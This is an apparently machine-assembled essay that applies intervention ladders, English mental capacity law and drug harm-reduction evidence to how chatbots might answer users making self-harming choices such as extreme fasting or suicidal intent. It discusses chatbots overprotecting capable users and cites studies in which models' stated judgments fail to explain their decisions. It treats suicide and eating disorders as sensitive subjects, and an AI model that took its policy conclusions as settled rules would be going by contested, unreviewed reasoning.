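# Graduated intervention ladders for AI systems facing self-harming user choices

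## What an intervention ladder is and which choices it is for

An intervention ladder is a list of possible responses to a risky situation, ordered from least to most intrusive, in which each higher step needs a stronger justification. The best-known one comes from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public health* (2007), a report by a British advisory body on how far governments may go to push people towards healthier lives. The idea is also relevant to AI systems such as ChatGPT, because people ask them for help with things that may hurt the person asking, and a chatbot can respond in many ways besides complying or refusing.

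Suppose an adult tells a chatbot that she wants to fast for considerably longer than doctors advise anyone to do unsupervised. She has fasted before, for religious reasons, and says she is healthy. She adds that the past few months have been bad and that she wants to feel in control of something again. She asks for a day-by-day plan.

If the chatbot simply writes the plan, it takes her word on her health. She may never hear that some common medicines and conditions make a long fast dangerous, or which symptoms mean she should stop. If her remark about control is an early sign of an eating disorder, the plan helps her act on it. If the chatbot refuses, she can fast anyway, perhaps with a plan from someone less careful, and she may leave out the bad months the next time she asks. And if the fast is a considered religious practice, refusing treats a competent adult as if she were ill.

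In between, the chatbot could ask what she meant about control, explain the risks, help with only part of the plan, or urge her to see a doctor first. The right response depends on what sort of choice she is making, which isn't clear from her message.

### Three kinds of self-harming choice

A self-harming choice is one whose main foreseeable harm falls on the chooser, whether or not she intends it. Examples include extreme fasting, risky drug use and suicide. Drunk driving is excluded because so much of the danger falls on other people, and the case for stopping it doesn't depend on the driver's own good.

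Some of these choices are risky but considered. A mountaineer knows that people die on the route and goes because the climb is worth the risk to him. He would avoid the harm if he could.

Other choices result from illness, intoxication or distress. A drunk man who decides to swim across a harbour at night also wants something other than the harm, but there is reason to doubt that he would make the same choice sober. A fast can be a considered practice for one person and a symptom of anorexia for another, even when their requests are worded almost identically. Many people make sound decisions while distressed, so distress alone doesn't show that someone is unable to decide.

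A person with suicidal intent is trying to die, so advice on making the activity safer, which is often the most useful thing anyone can offer the mountaineer, doesn't obviously apply. Death also makes mistakes irreversible, both for the person who acts and for anyone who misjudged how serious they were. Suicidal intent often occurs with illness or distress, but it needs its own category because waiting to see how things turn out is much more dangerous.

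A conversation can move between these kinds. The woman who wants to fast might mention a medical condition in her next message, or say that she doesn't much care whether she wakes up.

### Soft and hard paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with people against their will on the ground that it will do them good. John Stuart Mill made the classic case against it in *On Liberty* (1859), where he wrote that a person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* traces Mill's position to the worries that states will abuse a power to protect people from themselves and that outsiders will misjudge what is good for someone else.

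In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought an official could seize him and turn him back, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. If the bridge is only possibly dangerous, the official should warn him and let him choose, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

This is already soft paternalism, the view that interference is justified when a choice may be uninformed or not fully voluntary, including interference to find out whether the choice is informed and voluntary. Hard paternalism would sometimes override a choice that is both. The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), defended the soft version and rejected the hard one. That puts him closer to Mill than *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*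 may suggest when it contrasts him with Mill as someone who allows paternalistic grounds for coercion. Feinberg also argued that the standard of voluntariness should rise with the danger and with how hard the harm is to reverse, so a choice that is voluntary enough for a bad tattoo can fall far short of the standard for death.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects a person's mistakes about means, from strong paternalism, which rejects the person's ends. This distinction is easy to confuse with the previous one. If the woman is fasting because she believes it will cure an infection, telling her it won't is weak paternalism at most. Telling her that religious fasting is a foolish thing to want would be strong paternalism.

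Under soft paternalism, the chatbot may slow her down, ask questions and make sure she knows the risks. Once it has good reason to think that she understands them and means what she says, soft paternalism no longer justifies obstructing her. In practice, it is hard to decide how much reason is enough, because the chatbot has only her words to go on.

### The Nuffield ladder and its critics

The Nuffield Council's ladder has eight steps, which run as follows from the bottom.

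1. Do nothing, or only monitor the situation.
2. Provide information, for instance through a campaign that encourages people to walk more.
3. Enable choice, with programmes that help smokers quit, or with cycle lanes.
4. Change the default, so that a restaurant serves a healthier side dish unless the customer asks for chips.
5. Offer incentives, such as tax breaks on bicycles for commuting.
6. Impose disincentives, such as cigarette taxes.
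7. Restrict choice, for instance by taking unhealthy ingredients out of food.
8. Eliminate choice, as in the compulsory isolation of patients with an infectious disease.

Higher steps need stronger justification, and a government has to weigh the expected benefit against the lost freedom. The bottom step, doing nothing, also needs justification. The Council treats it as a value judgement that may lead to deaths, as it would if a country had no speed limits. It also describes the ladder as a way to compare options that doesn't provide a formula for choosing one.

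Two of the Council's examples show why a formula would be hard to write. British campaigns urged people to wear seat belts, but use became nearly universal only when the law required it. The Council concludes that governments should try information first and may need something more invasive when it fails. In the other example, a cycling safety course for Australian children, a step very low on the ladder, raised the overall risk of injury and doubled it in boys, probably because the children or their parents grew more confident.

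The ladder has to be adapted for chatbots. A chatbot cannot levy taxes or isolate anyone, so it needs its own list of steps. The Council also wants coercive policies to have a political mandate, which voters can give a government but nobody has given a software company. However, a chatbot talks to one person at a time and can ask her what is going on, which a government making policy for millions of people cannot easily do.

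The sharpest criticism of the ladder is by Dawson (2016), in *Snakes and Ladders*. The Council says that many values matter in public health, fairness and wellbeing among them, and then ranks every policy by its effect on liberty alone. Dawson thinks that it has to give up one or the other. He also finds the steps badly ordered. It is hard to see why a cycle lane restricts anyone more than a leaflet does, or why taxing tobacco is more of an interference than paying smokers to quit. And monitoring a disease can take a great deal of work, so it hardly belongs on the same step as doing nothing. (The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Responding to public health threats*, a revision from May 2022 written with COVID-19 in mind, does separate those two.)

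Dawson worries most that a ladder encourages policy makers to start at the bottom and move up only after each step has failed. Suppose a country's alcohol use is rising and there is good evidence that information will make no difference. Higher prices might work but fall hardest on the poor. Limits on where and when shops can sell alcohol are further up the ladder, but might be both fairer and more effective. Dawson would want the government to consider all of this from the start.

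Some evidence supports the pattern he describes. *The impact of interventions to promote healthier ready‐to‐eat meals*, a systematic review of measures in places that sell prepared food, found mostly information and choice-enabling measures, and judged these likely to be less effective and less equitable than higher steps on the ladder. But the review found very little evidence on those higher steps, so the comparison is lopsided.

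For chatbots, this objection rules out requiring a system to start at the bottom of the ladder. Someone who says that he intends to kill himself tonight should not get general information first and something stronger only if that fails. But the objection does not show that restrictiveness is irrelevant. Byskov (2019), in *Qualitative and quantitative interpretations of the least restrictive means*, replies that the principle can include an "other things equal" clause, so that it favours the less restrictive of two measures only when they are equally effective and equally good for people's wellbeing. This principle is more modest than the one Dawson attacks, and it is sufficient for a chatbot.

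Byskov objects that counting lost options ignores which options matter. Losing the choice between two equally good washing liquids is trivial compared with losing the ability to care for one's children. By that standard, a chatbot that withholds one detail from a fasting plan takes very little from most people. Contacting a user's family without her agreement takes away her control over who knows about her situation, which may be what she most wanted to keep.

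In *A balanced intervention ladder* (2015), Griffiths and West raise a different problem from Dawson's. The Nuffield ladder is based on the assumption that people are most autonomous when nobody intervenes, so every step up counts as a loss. They propose a two-sided ladder on which interventions can increase or reduce autonomy, and argue that some increase it even on Mill's view of liberty. One later study used this idea to sort Australian policy proposals. According to *A scoping review of studies applying the Nuffield’s ‘intervention ladder’ framework* (Ramamoorthy, Muhajarine and Gauvin, 2025), the study coded information and enabling choice as gains in autonomy, changed defaults as neutral, and everything from incentives upwards as a loss.

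If the woman takes a medicine that makes fasting dangerous and doesn't know it, telling her helps her run her own life, so the chatbot needs no special justification for telling her. But not all talk belongs on the positive side. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics observes that people who are only half persuaded can find requests to change their behaviour a nuisance, even when the requests only give information. A fourth warning in the same conversation probably doesn't increase anyone's autonomy.

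Ramamoorthy and colleagues also point out that the lower steps depend more on the person. Information works only if she reads it, believes it and acts on it. It's reasonable to expect this of the mountaineer, but less so of someone who is drunk, starved or in despair. This is a reason to consider higher steps for such people that doesn't depend on respecting them less.

Paetkau (2024), in *Ladders and stairs*, objects that intervention ladders focus on individual behaviour rather than its causes. With chatbots, the cause that a company can most directly change is the product itself. If a system's design makes harmful conversations more likely, the company should fix the design, and choosing the right step on the ladder in a single conversation is no substitute.

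### Stepped care and the least restrictive effective step

Dawson traces the idea of a "least restrictive alternative" to American court decisions on mental health, rather than to public health, and distinguishes two readings of it. In the first, officials settle the goal and then choose the least intrusive means that achieves it. In the second, they try a gentler measure and move to a harsher one only after it has failed.

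Psychotherapy services combine the two in a system called stepped care. Someone with mild depression might start with guided self-help (a workbook or online course with brief support from a practitioner) and move on to regular sessions with a fully trained therapist if that doesn't help. In a 2005 article in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, Peter Bower and Simon Gilbody defined stepped care by two features. The first treatment should be the least restrictive one available that is still likely to produce a significant gain in health, and the service should monitor results systematically and step the patient up if the gain doesn't come. "Restrictive" here refers to the cost and inconvenience to the patient and the amount of specialist time required.

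Stepped care allows some patients to skip the lower steps. England's talking therapy services send people with post-traumatic stress disorder straight to a full course of therapy, because lighter treatments aren't expected to work for them. This answers much of Dawson's complaint about patients moving from one failed treatment to the next, since a service can use existing evidence to rule out a step before a patient tries it.

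Two tests follow from this. A step fails the restrictiveness test, and is over-restriction, if another step would reduce the harm enough while leaving the person freer. *Putting Public Health Ethics into Practice* puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict, who has to show that a less restrictive measure cannot reach the goal. A step fails the sufficiency test, and is under-intervention, if it is not likely to reduce the harm enough. The least restrictive effective step passes both tests. It is the step *s* that minimises *R(s)* subject to *H(s) ≤ t*, where *R(s)* is how much the step limits the person's freedom, *H(s)* is the harm expected after taking it, and *t* is the most harm one is prepared to accept.

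Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows that almost everything depends on *t*. Dawson makes this point against the version that fixes the goal first, asking what would stop someone who wants a harsher policy from changing the goal. If the chatbot's goal is that the woman should not fast, information fails the sufficiency test, and so does nearly everything else a chatbot can do. But if the goal is only that she should not fast without knowing the risks, a few questions and a clear answer may be enough. Setting *t* close to zero for a considered choice is hard paternalism, even if the resulting step is gentle.

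Proportionality puts some limit on this. Byskov, following earlier work in public health ethics, requires that a measure's benefit outweigh what it infringes, and treats this as a separate condition that comes before the search for the least restrictive means. Isolating someone for days would stop a common cold from spreading, but it would be wrong even if nothing milder would work.

So the three kinds of choice need different values of *t*. For a risky but considered choice, "enough" means the person understands the risks and avoids the injuries she would want to avoid. When the choice may come from illness, drink or distress, it means keeping her safe until she can decide properly, often by delaying the choice. For suicidal intent, it means she stays alive.

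Monitoring and then stepping up the response works only when failure is visible and the person can recover from it. If a patient doesn't improve with guided self-help, a therapist can see this in the next questionnaire and offer something else. A chatbot may not get another chance to check, because the user can close the window and never come back, and no later step can help someone who has died by suicide. The less a system can see of what happens next, and the worse the outcome of a wrong guess, the more its first step has to be sufficient on its own.

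## How the law decides whether a person may make a harmful choice

Soft paternalism permits interference while there is doubt about whether a choice is informed and voluntary. Courts have to resolve that doubt, sometimes within days and with a life at stake. In England and Wales they do so under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which is based on decision-making capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. An adult who has capacity can refuse medical treatment even if he will die without it. If he lacks capacity, others can decide for him.

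### The principles and the test

The Act begins with five principles.

1. Everyone must presume that a person has capacity until someone proves otherwise.
2. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help him decide have failed.
3. An unwise decision does not by itself show that a person is unable to decide.
4. Whatever others do or decide for a person who lacks capacity must be in his best interests.
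5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive of his rights and freedom would achieve the purpose as effectively.

The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give two examples of practicable help: finding a place where the person feels comfortable, and bringing in an expert who can help them express their views.

The rule on less restrictive options resembles the modest principle that Byskov defends, because it compares only options that work equally well. Its scope is narrow, though. In the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* it protects people who lack capacity from more control than they need. With a capable patient, doctors never get as far as looking for the gentlest way to override a refusal, because they may not override it at all. (The Mental Health Act 1983 is a large exception. It allows doctors to detain people and treat a mental disorder without consent,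 whether or not they have capacity.)

Sections 2 and 3 set out the test. A person must be able to understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision by any means. A person who cannot do one of these things lacks capacity, but only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary. The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. Retaining it briefly can be enough, and a person who can follow an explanation in simple language or with pictures counts as understanding it.

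In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, the High Court judge MacDonald (2015) stressed that an illness removes capacity only if it makes the person unable to decide, not if it merely makes the decision harder. Courts therefore ask first whether the person can make the decision and, if not, whether an impairment is the reason. Starting from the diagnosis makes it too easy to assume that the illness causes the inability.

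### Three judgments

The best-known case from before the Act is *Re C*, which the High Court decided in October 1993. C was a 68-year-old man with chronic paranoid schizophrenia who had lived in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, for almost thirty years. He developed gangrene in one foot. According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary on the case, a surgeon put C's chance of surviving without amputation at 15 per cent at best. C replied that he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. But the hospital refused to rule out amputating later, so he asked the court to forbid it.

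According to *Patient can refuse treatment*, The Independent's law report on the case, Mr Justice Thorpe divided the decision into three stages: taking in and retaining the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. The difficult stage was belief, because an outside psychiatrist testified that C didn't really believe he might die soon, and that it was unclear whether this came from his illness or from ordinary conviction. However, there was no evidence that C's delusions of persecution had led him to blame the state of his foot on the people treating him. Thorpe found that C understood the information and believed it in his own way, and granted the injunction.

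C's psychiatrist had been sure C lacked capacity. Thorpe gave her view less weight partly because she did not know that the smaller operation had reduced the danger. He thought her belief that C was about to die had influenced her judgment of whether C could decide.

The 2015 case concerned another patient known only as C (here "Ms C"). A suicide attempt had damaged her kidneys, and she needed dialysis to stay alive. She refused to continue it, although one of her doctors put the chance that her kidneys would recover at 85 to 95 per cent. Within a year she had gone through breast cancer and lost her relationship, her business and her home. She found the treatment painful and exhausting, dreaded a lifetime of it, and did not want to grow old without the glamorous life she had always valued.

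The hospital accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate a decision, so the court had to decide whether she could use or weigh her prognosis. Two psychiatrists thought she couldn't, because she insisted that she would not recover and seemed unable to imagine recovering. MacDonald found in the medical notes that her doctors had often told her the outcome was uncertain. On a single day, she told one psychiatrist that there was only a sliver of hope and another that she knew she could get better but didn't want to. Several of her reasons for refusing didn't depend on the prognosis. He concluded that she had considered the chance of recovery and given it no weight, which the law allows.

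The judge dismissed the hospital's application, and Ms C died later that month. Because she had capacity, her doctors could not force dialysis on her, which is about as high as an intervention ladder goes. The judge made clear that they could still try to persuade her, and they could keep offering treatment.

In *A Local Authority v E* (2012), the same element led to the opposite result. E, a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia, was refusing food, and her doctors had begun end-of-life care with her parents' support. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others*, she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate her decision. But Mr Justice Peter Jackson found that the compulsion to keep calories out had become "the card that trumps all others", so she could not meaningfully weigh the pros and cons of eating. The sedatives she was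 taking as part of her end-of-life care further impaired her ability to do so.

E had also signed two documents in 2011 refusing life-prolonging treatment. UK Human Rights Blog's *Judge orders that anorexic woman can be force-fed* (2012) reports that the judge upheld neither. The later one met the legal formalities, but he rejected it because nobody had fully assessed her capacity when she signed it, and doctors detained her under the Mental Health Act that same day. He then decided that forced feeding, probably for a year or more, was in her best interests, although the evidence indicated only a 20 per cent chance of recovery.

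Ms C and E were both articulate, and each let something outweigh her own survival. The legal difference is that Ms C gave her prognosis no weight because of her values, while E's illness prevented her from giving any weight to the case for eating. This difference is hard to judge from outside. Ms C's daughters could testify that she had held the same values for decades, and she had once agreed to resume dialysis after an hour's conversation involving her father and a friend. E had been ill since her early teens, so there was much less healthy adult life to compare with.

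### What incapacity permits

A person can have the capacity to make one decision but not another. *Anorexia*, a table of English judgments (Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn, 2024), includes the case of a woman who lacked capacity to decide about nutrition but could consent to antibiotics and pain relief. In another case, doctors thought a woman could not weigh decisions about her anorexia but could weigh decisions about alcohol, which had severely damaged her liver. Her drinking changed with events, and she seemed to choose when to drink more or less.

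A finding of incapacity doesn't automatically lead to force either. In a 2016 case in the same table, the judge chose voluntary treatment at home over feeding under restraint or sedation for a woman whose anorexia had resisted treatment for three decades. In 2020 another judge found that a 28-year-old lacked capacity to decide about treatment, but held that she should receive only the care she accepted. Incapacity makes the higher steps available, but someone must still show that one of them would do enough good to justify using it.

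The classic American case is *Lake v. Cameron*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1966. Police had found Catherine Lake, a confused woman of about sixty, wandering in the city, and a court had committed her to a large psychiatric hospital. She was no danger to others. Judge David Bazelon held that the government had to look into alternatives to full-time confinement, and that a poor and confused woman should not have to find them herself. He suggested options including an identity card, visits from a nurse, and day care. Judge Warren Burger dissented, arguing that courts should not do the work of social agencies.

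When the case went back to the lower court, the court found no suitable alternative, and Lake stayed in the hospital. A duty to consider gentler steps achieves little if nobody has created any, as with a chatbot that can only comply or refuse.

### The four-abilities model

The leading account of capacity in the United States, by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, lists four abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Their interview for treatment decisions, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T), measures each one. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer*, a German study that used the interview, describes appreciation as the ability to relate information to one's own situation.

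Most of this corresponds to the English test, but appreciation fits less neatly. A man who can repeat the survival odds for gangrene but thinks they don't apply to him has understanding without appreciation. Thorpe's belief stage dealt with this directly. The 2005 Act has no such stage, so judges have to treat disbelief as a failure to understand or to use the information.

The American model is also hard to apply to anorexia. Jacinta Tan and colleagues interviewed ten young women with the illness for a 2003 study. They generally did well on the MacCAT-T, but some said anorexia had changed their values, so that being thin mattered more to them than staying alive. Someone can reason well from values that an illness has altered, and a conversation that tests only knowledge and logic will probably miss the change.

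### Should the standard rise with the risk?

The American bioethicist James Drane proposed in the 1980s that the standard for capacity should depend on what the patient is choosing. To accept a safe and effective treatment, she only needs to know roughly what is happening and go along with it. When the benefits are less certain, she has to understand the options. To refuse a treatment that would save her life, she must appreciate what refusal means and give reasons that fit her own beliefs and values.

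Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989). Any threshold for competence will stop some people who can decide and fail to protect some who can't. As the possible harm grows, failing to protect becomes the worse mistake, so they would raise the threshold. They accepted that a patient could then be competent to consent to a treatment but not to refuse it.

Critics, among them the philosopher Mark Wicclair, find this asymmetry hard to believe. Saying yes and saying no require the same information and the same comparison, so if a patient can think well enough to say yes, it is odd to call her incapable when she says no. They also worry that doctors will find patients incapable whenever they dislike the answer. Ian Wilks defended the asymmetry with the analogy that someone might be competent to walk a tightrope with a net below but not without one. The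 critics can reply that removing the net doesn't make the rope harder to walk, but only makes us want to be surer that the walker won't fall.

Simple arithmetic supports the critics. Let *p* be the probability that a person lacks capacity, *A* the harm of overriding someone who has it, and *D* the harm of failing to protect someone who lacks it. Overriding has the lower expected harm when *p > A/(A + D)*. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to exceed 50 per cent. If failing to protect is nine times as bad, anything over 10 per cent is enough, though that rule could override nine capable people for every incapable one. Higher stakes therefore change how much evidence of capacity others should want, but not what the person has to be able to do.

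English judges have disagreed about whether a more serious decision requires greater capacity. In *Re T*, a 1992 blood transfusion case, Lord Donaldson said that a graver refusal does. *The Right to Choose* points out that the court used this principle to override the written refusal of a woman with no mental illness, who had signed under her mother's influence and perhaps without knowing that she might need blood to survive. MacDonald held that the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to capacity, and the Act sets the standard of proof at the balance of probabilities however high the stakes are. Jackson's call for a full assessment of E's "momentous" decision is best read as a demand for better evidence.

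The arithmetic also supports having a ladder, because *A* depends on the step. Slight doubt justifies asking a capable adult one more question, which burdens her very little, but not contacting her family, which burdens her much more. Feinberg's view that the standard of voluntariness should rise with the danger is easiest to defend in this form.

### The challenge from disability rights

A more radical objection is that nobody should lose the right to decide by failing such a test. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), which the United Kingdom has ratified, gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that states may not deny anyone legal capacity because of poor decision-making skills. It objected that tests of mental capacity are applied mainly to disabled people,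 and that they assume the inner workings of the mind can be assessed accurately. The Act is open to the first complaint because it requires an impairment, so a healthy person who reasons just as badly keeps the right to decide.

The committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions instead of having others decide for them. If someone's wishes remain unclear after every effort to learn them, others should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not on her best interests.

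Many psychiatrists and lawyers reject this reading of the convention. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that it could lead people with severe mental illness to lose their health or their lives. The committee's own standard is also hard to apply when a person's wishes conflict. E did not want to eat, but the court's expert didn't think she wanted to die. Anyone interpreting her will has to decide which wish to follow, and this looks a lot like the judgment the committee hoped to avoid.

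Still, the discrimination complaint is strong for chatbots. If a user mentions that she is autistic or has bipolar disorder, a system could easily become more restrictive about everything she asks. The Act forbids similar reasoning, since nobody may infer incapacity from unjustified assumptions about a person's condition or behaviour.

### What a conversation can reveal

Doctors need capacity law because they want to do things to a patient's body. A chatbot that declines to write a fasting plan does nothing to the user's body, so no court has to find the user incapable first. The legal test is still a useful guide to when a chatbot should stop second-guessing someone. A conversation with the woman who wants to fast could cover part of the test.

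| Element | What her messages can show | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Whether she can explain the risks in her own words | Whether she copied the explanation |
| Retain | Whether she still takes the risks into account later on | What she remembers away from the screen |
| Use or weigh | Her reasons, and whether new facts change them | A compulsion behind sensible-sounding reasons |
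| Communicate | What she is asking for | Whether someone is pressing her to ask |
| Impairment as the cause | What she discloses, or sudden incoherence | Undisclosed illness, medicines or drink |

Both cases under the Act were decided on whether the person could use or weigh the relevant information, which is the element of capacity that is hardest to judge reliably from text. MacDonald called Ms C's case finely balanced even though he had weeks of hospital notes, evidence from three psychiatrists and both elder daughters, and records of two bedside visits.

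Trained assessors also have trouble judging decision-making capacity. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* says that the research version of the MacArthur interview takes about 15 minutes and requires a trained administrator. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* reports that the treatment version depends heavily on verbal ability, which can disadvantage people with dementia. A chatbot can judge people only by their words, so it may overrate the capacity of fluent people and underrate that of people who write badly.

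Research on whether language models can assess capacity has barely begun. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, tested models on standardised case descriptions and compared their answers with the recommendations of interdisciplinary medical boards in Turkey. This method suits guardianship, where specialists have already examined the person. It doesn't test the harder part of a chatbot's task, getting the relevant facts from someone who may not volunteer them.

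*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska et al., 2026) compared seven language models with 18 physicians and 17 psychologists on decisions about support for people with neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well a patient functioned were not significantly associated with decisions about whether the patient qualified for support. The models rated themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did (mean scores of 41.4 and 29.0), but humility was unrelated to consistency. Seven models is a small sample, and eligibility for support is a different question from capacity. Still, the results suggest that a model's description of a user's abilities may not explain its decision, and that a modest tone is not evidence of good judgment.

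Capacity assessments may also be biased towards protection. MacDonald quotes an earlier judge's warning that professionals who help vulnerable adults can feel drawn to the more protective outcome and lose their detachment. C's psychiatrist in the gangrene case seems to have lost detachment in this way. A company that fears lawsuits over harmed users has a similar incentive to overprotect, and capable users who are refused unnecessarily rarely sue.

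### Support before judgment, in dialogue

If the woman seems not to grasp the danger, a chatbot following the Act's approach would try to help her understand it before drawing any conclusion. It could ask whether she takes any medicines and explain in plain words why that matters. It could ask what would make her stop the fast early, which tests understanding better than asking whether she understands. It could leave a short list of warning signs on the screen so she doesn't have to remember them. The research version of the MacArthur interview does something similar with printed cards. The chatbot could also suggest talking the plan over with someone she trusts, as Ms C did when she changed her mind.

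Capacity can change over time, so supporting a person's decision includes considering when he makes it. Lord Donaldson listed confusion, shock, fatigue, pain and drugs among the things that can temporarily remove capacity. A user who has been drinking at three in the morning may be able to make the same decision after breakfast, so suggesting that he wait can be the only intervention needed. For the same reason, a chatbot with memory should not store a judgment about whether a user has capacity and apply it a month later.

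Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 older people with cognitive impairment used AI health tools. They interviewed 31 of them directly, and caregivers represented the other 14. Restrictions and caregiver oversight helped people with severe impairment but could limit the autonomy of those with mild impairment. The conflict between safety and autonomy became harder to see as impairment grew, because people were less able to notice or resist the limits. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a restriction is right. Interviews like these can't measure how often each problem occurs, but they are evidence against using one protective setting for everyone.

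### Suicidal intent and minors

The law protected Ms C from treatment she refused, but it gave her no right to anyone's help in dying. In England and Wales, encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime even if the person has capacity. Her case therefore doesn't imply that a chatbot should presume a suicidal user has capacity and then help them die. A chatbot can also refuse to help without judging whether the user is competent.

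The presumption of capacity also works best when someone can rebut it in time. Ms C's doctors could assess her repeatedly and take the question to a judge while she was still on dialysis. A chatbot may have only a few messages to go on, and the person's wish to die could change by morning. So when there are signs of suicidal intent, it should first try to keep the person alive, without assuming that they have or lack capacity. Whether anyone should then send emergency services without the person's agreement is a separate question, since doing so can also cause harm.

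The law starts from a different position for minors. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that the Act covers people aged 16 and over. Younger patients in England have to show that they are mature enough to consent to treatment, and courts can override a refusal of life-saving treatment by anyone under 18, even if the patient is competent. A chatbot often doesn't know a user's age, and someone who writes well about fasting may be 14. If she mentions her school year or hiding meals from her parents, the presumption that protects an adult's choice no longer applies, and the chatbot should not write the fasting plan.

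## Drug harm reduction, from supervised consumption sites to the Sam Nelson case

Harm reduction means reducing the damage from a risky behaviour without requiring the person to stop first. It became a public health strategy in the 1980s, when HIV was spreading among people who shared needles, and most of the evidence still comes from drug services. Staff at these services have long had to decide how to help someone who may take the risk anyway, and the same problem arises in chatbot conversations.

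### Four services

A needle exchange gives sterile needles to people who inject drugs and takes back used ones. HIV and hepatitis C spread through blood left in shared syringes, so people with clean ones have less reason to share. Esther Aspinall and colleagues pooled studies in 2014 and found about a third less HIV transmission where people used exchanges, though the uncertainty range just included no effect. In the better-designed studies, the reduction was 58 per cent. None of this evidence comes from randomised trials, because it would be unethical to assign people to share needles.

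The medicine naloxone displaces opioids such as heroin and fentanyl from receptors in the brain and can restore breathing within minutes. It does not reverse the effects of alcohol or most sedatives. People who have overdosed can't give it to themselves, so programmes train drug users, their friends and their families to carry it. Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) compared 19 Massachusetts communities over eight years. Compared with places and years in which nobody had been trained, opioid overdose death rates were 27 per cent lower where programmes had trained some people and 46 per cent lower where they had trained the most.

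Drug checking services test a sample and tell its owner what is in it, usually with advice from a health worker. When the criminologist Fiona Measham studied a service at an English festival in 2016, about one sample in five was not what the buyer expected, and many of the people who learned this handed over the rest to be destroyed. It is much less clear whether drug checking prevents deaths, because most studies record only what people do or intend to do right after the test.

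At a supervised consumption site, people take drugs they bring, using sterile equipment, while trained staff watch. If someone's breathing slows, the staff give oxygen or naloxone at once. They also treat wounds and offer referrals to addiction treatment. Alex Kral and colleagues (2020) followed an unauthorised site in the United States for five years. Visitors injected 10,514 times and had 33 opioid overdoses, all of which staff reversed.

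All four services sit low on an intervention ladder, because they inform people or give them safer options without taking any away. Supervised consumption also adds the monitoring that stepped care depends on, so a nurse can see when a visitor turns blue and doesn't have to predict it.

### Insite and later evidence

Insite, in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, opened in September 2003 as North America's first legal supervised injection site. In a 2011 *Lancet* paper, Brandon Marshall and colleagues used coroners' records of 290 overdose deaths in the city between 2001 and 2005 to compare the blocks within 500 metres of Insite with the rest of Vancouver, before and after it opened. The death rate fell by 35 per cent near the site, from 253.8 to 165.1 per 100,000 person-years, and by 9 per cent elsewhere, from 7.6 to 6.9.

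Comparing the two areas helps rule out citywide explanations, such as a change in the heroin supply, but not other changes specific to the Downtown Eastside. Critics wrote to *The Lancet* that a police crackdown had begun there a few months before Insite opened and might have moved drug users elsewhere, which Marshall's team disputed. Only 89 of the deaths happened near the site, and the difference between the two trends was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

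Much of the other research is also about Insite, which was the subject of 16 of the 22 studies in a 2021 review of supervised injection by Tamar Levengood and colleagues. A study of Toronto by Indhu Rammohan and colleagues (2024) is therefore useful, especially because the city's sites opened after fentanyl had made the drug supply far more lethal. Overdose deaths fell by about two-thirds in the neighbourhoods that got a site and did not change significantly in the others. However, Dimitra Panagiotoglou and Jihoon Lim (2022) built a statistical comparison for each Ontario health region with sites and found no consistent effect on deaths across whole regions. Both results can be true, since a site can protect only people who can get to it and who arrive before taking the drug.

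The HEALing Communities Study (2024), which randomised 67 American communities, has the strongest design in this field. Half received money and help to expand naloxone distribution, medication for opioid addiction and safer prescribing. They had 47.2 opioid overdose deaths per 100,000 adults, against 51.7 in the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the funded communities had started only 38 per cent of their planned measures when the comparison year began. The trial shows that such a package is hard to roll out quickly, but does not establish how much the services achieve once they are running.

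### Does safer use encourage use?

The oldest objection to harm reduction is that people will take more risks if the consequences are less severe. A cycling course that raised injuries among Australian children shows this can happen.

Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee (2022) compared American states before and after they widened access to naloxone. They found more opioid-related emergency visits and thefts, and no overall fall in deaths. Daniel Rees and colleagues, using a similar approach, found that such laws were associated with 9 to 11 per cent fewer opioid deaths. Such studies are sensitive to the years they cover and how they date each law, and fentanyl was reaching different states at different times. Analisa Packham (2022) found that new needle exchanges reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18 per cent, but opioid deaths rose in the same counties.

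Research on Insite, Vancouver's supervised injection site, mostly suggests that it did not encourage drug use. Thomas Kerr and colleagues (2006) followed 871 people who injected drugs and found little change in how many stopped or relapsed after Insite opened. In a later survey of more than a thousand Insite users, one person had injected for the first time there. Evan Wood and colleagues (2007) found that Insite's users entered detoxification programmes over 30 per cent more often in the year after it opened. The same research group did all three studies, and the first two relied largely on self-reports.

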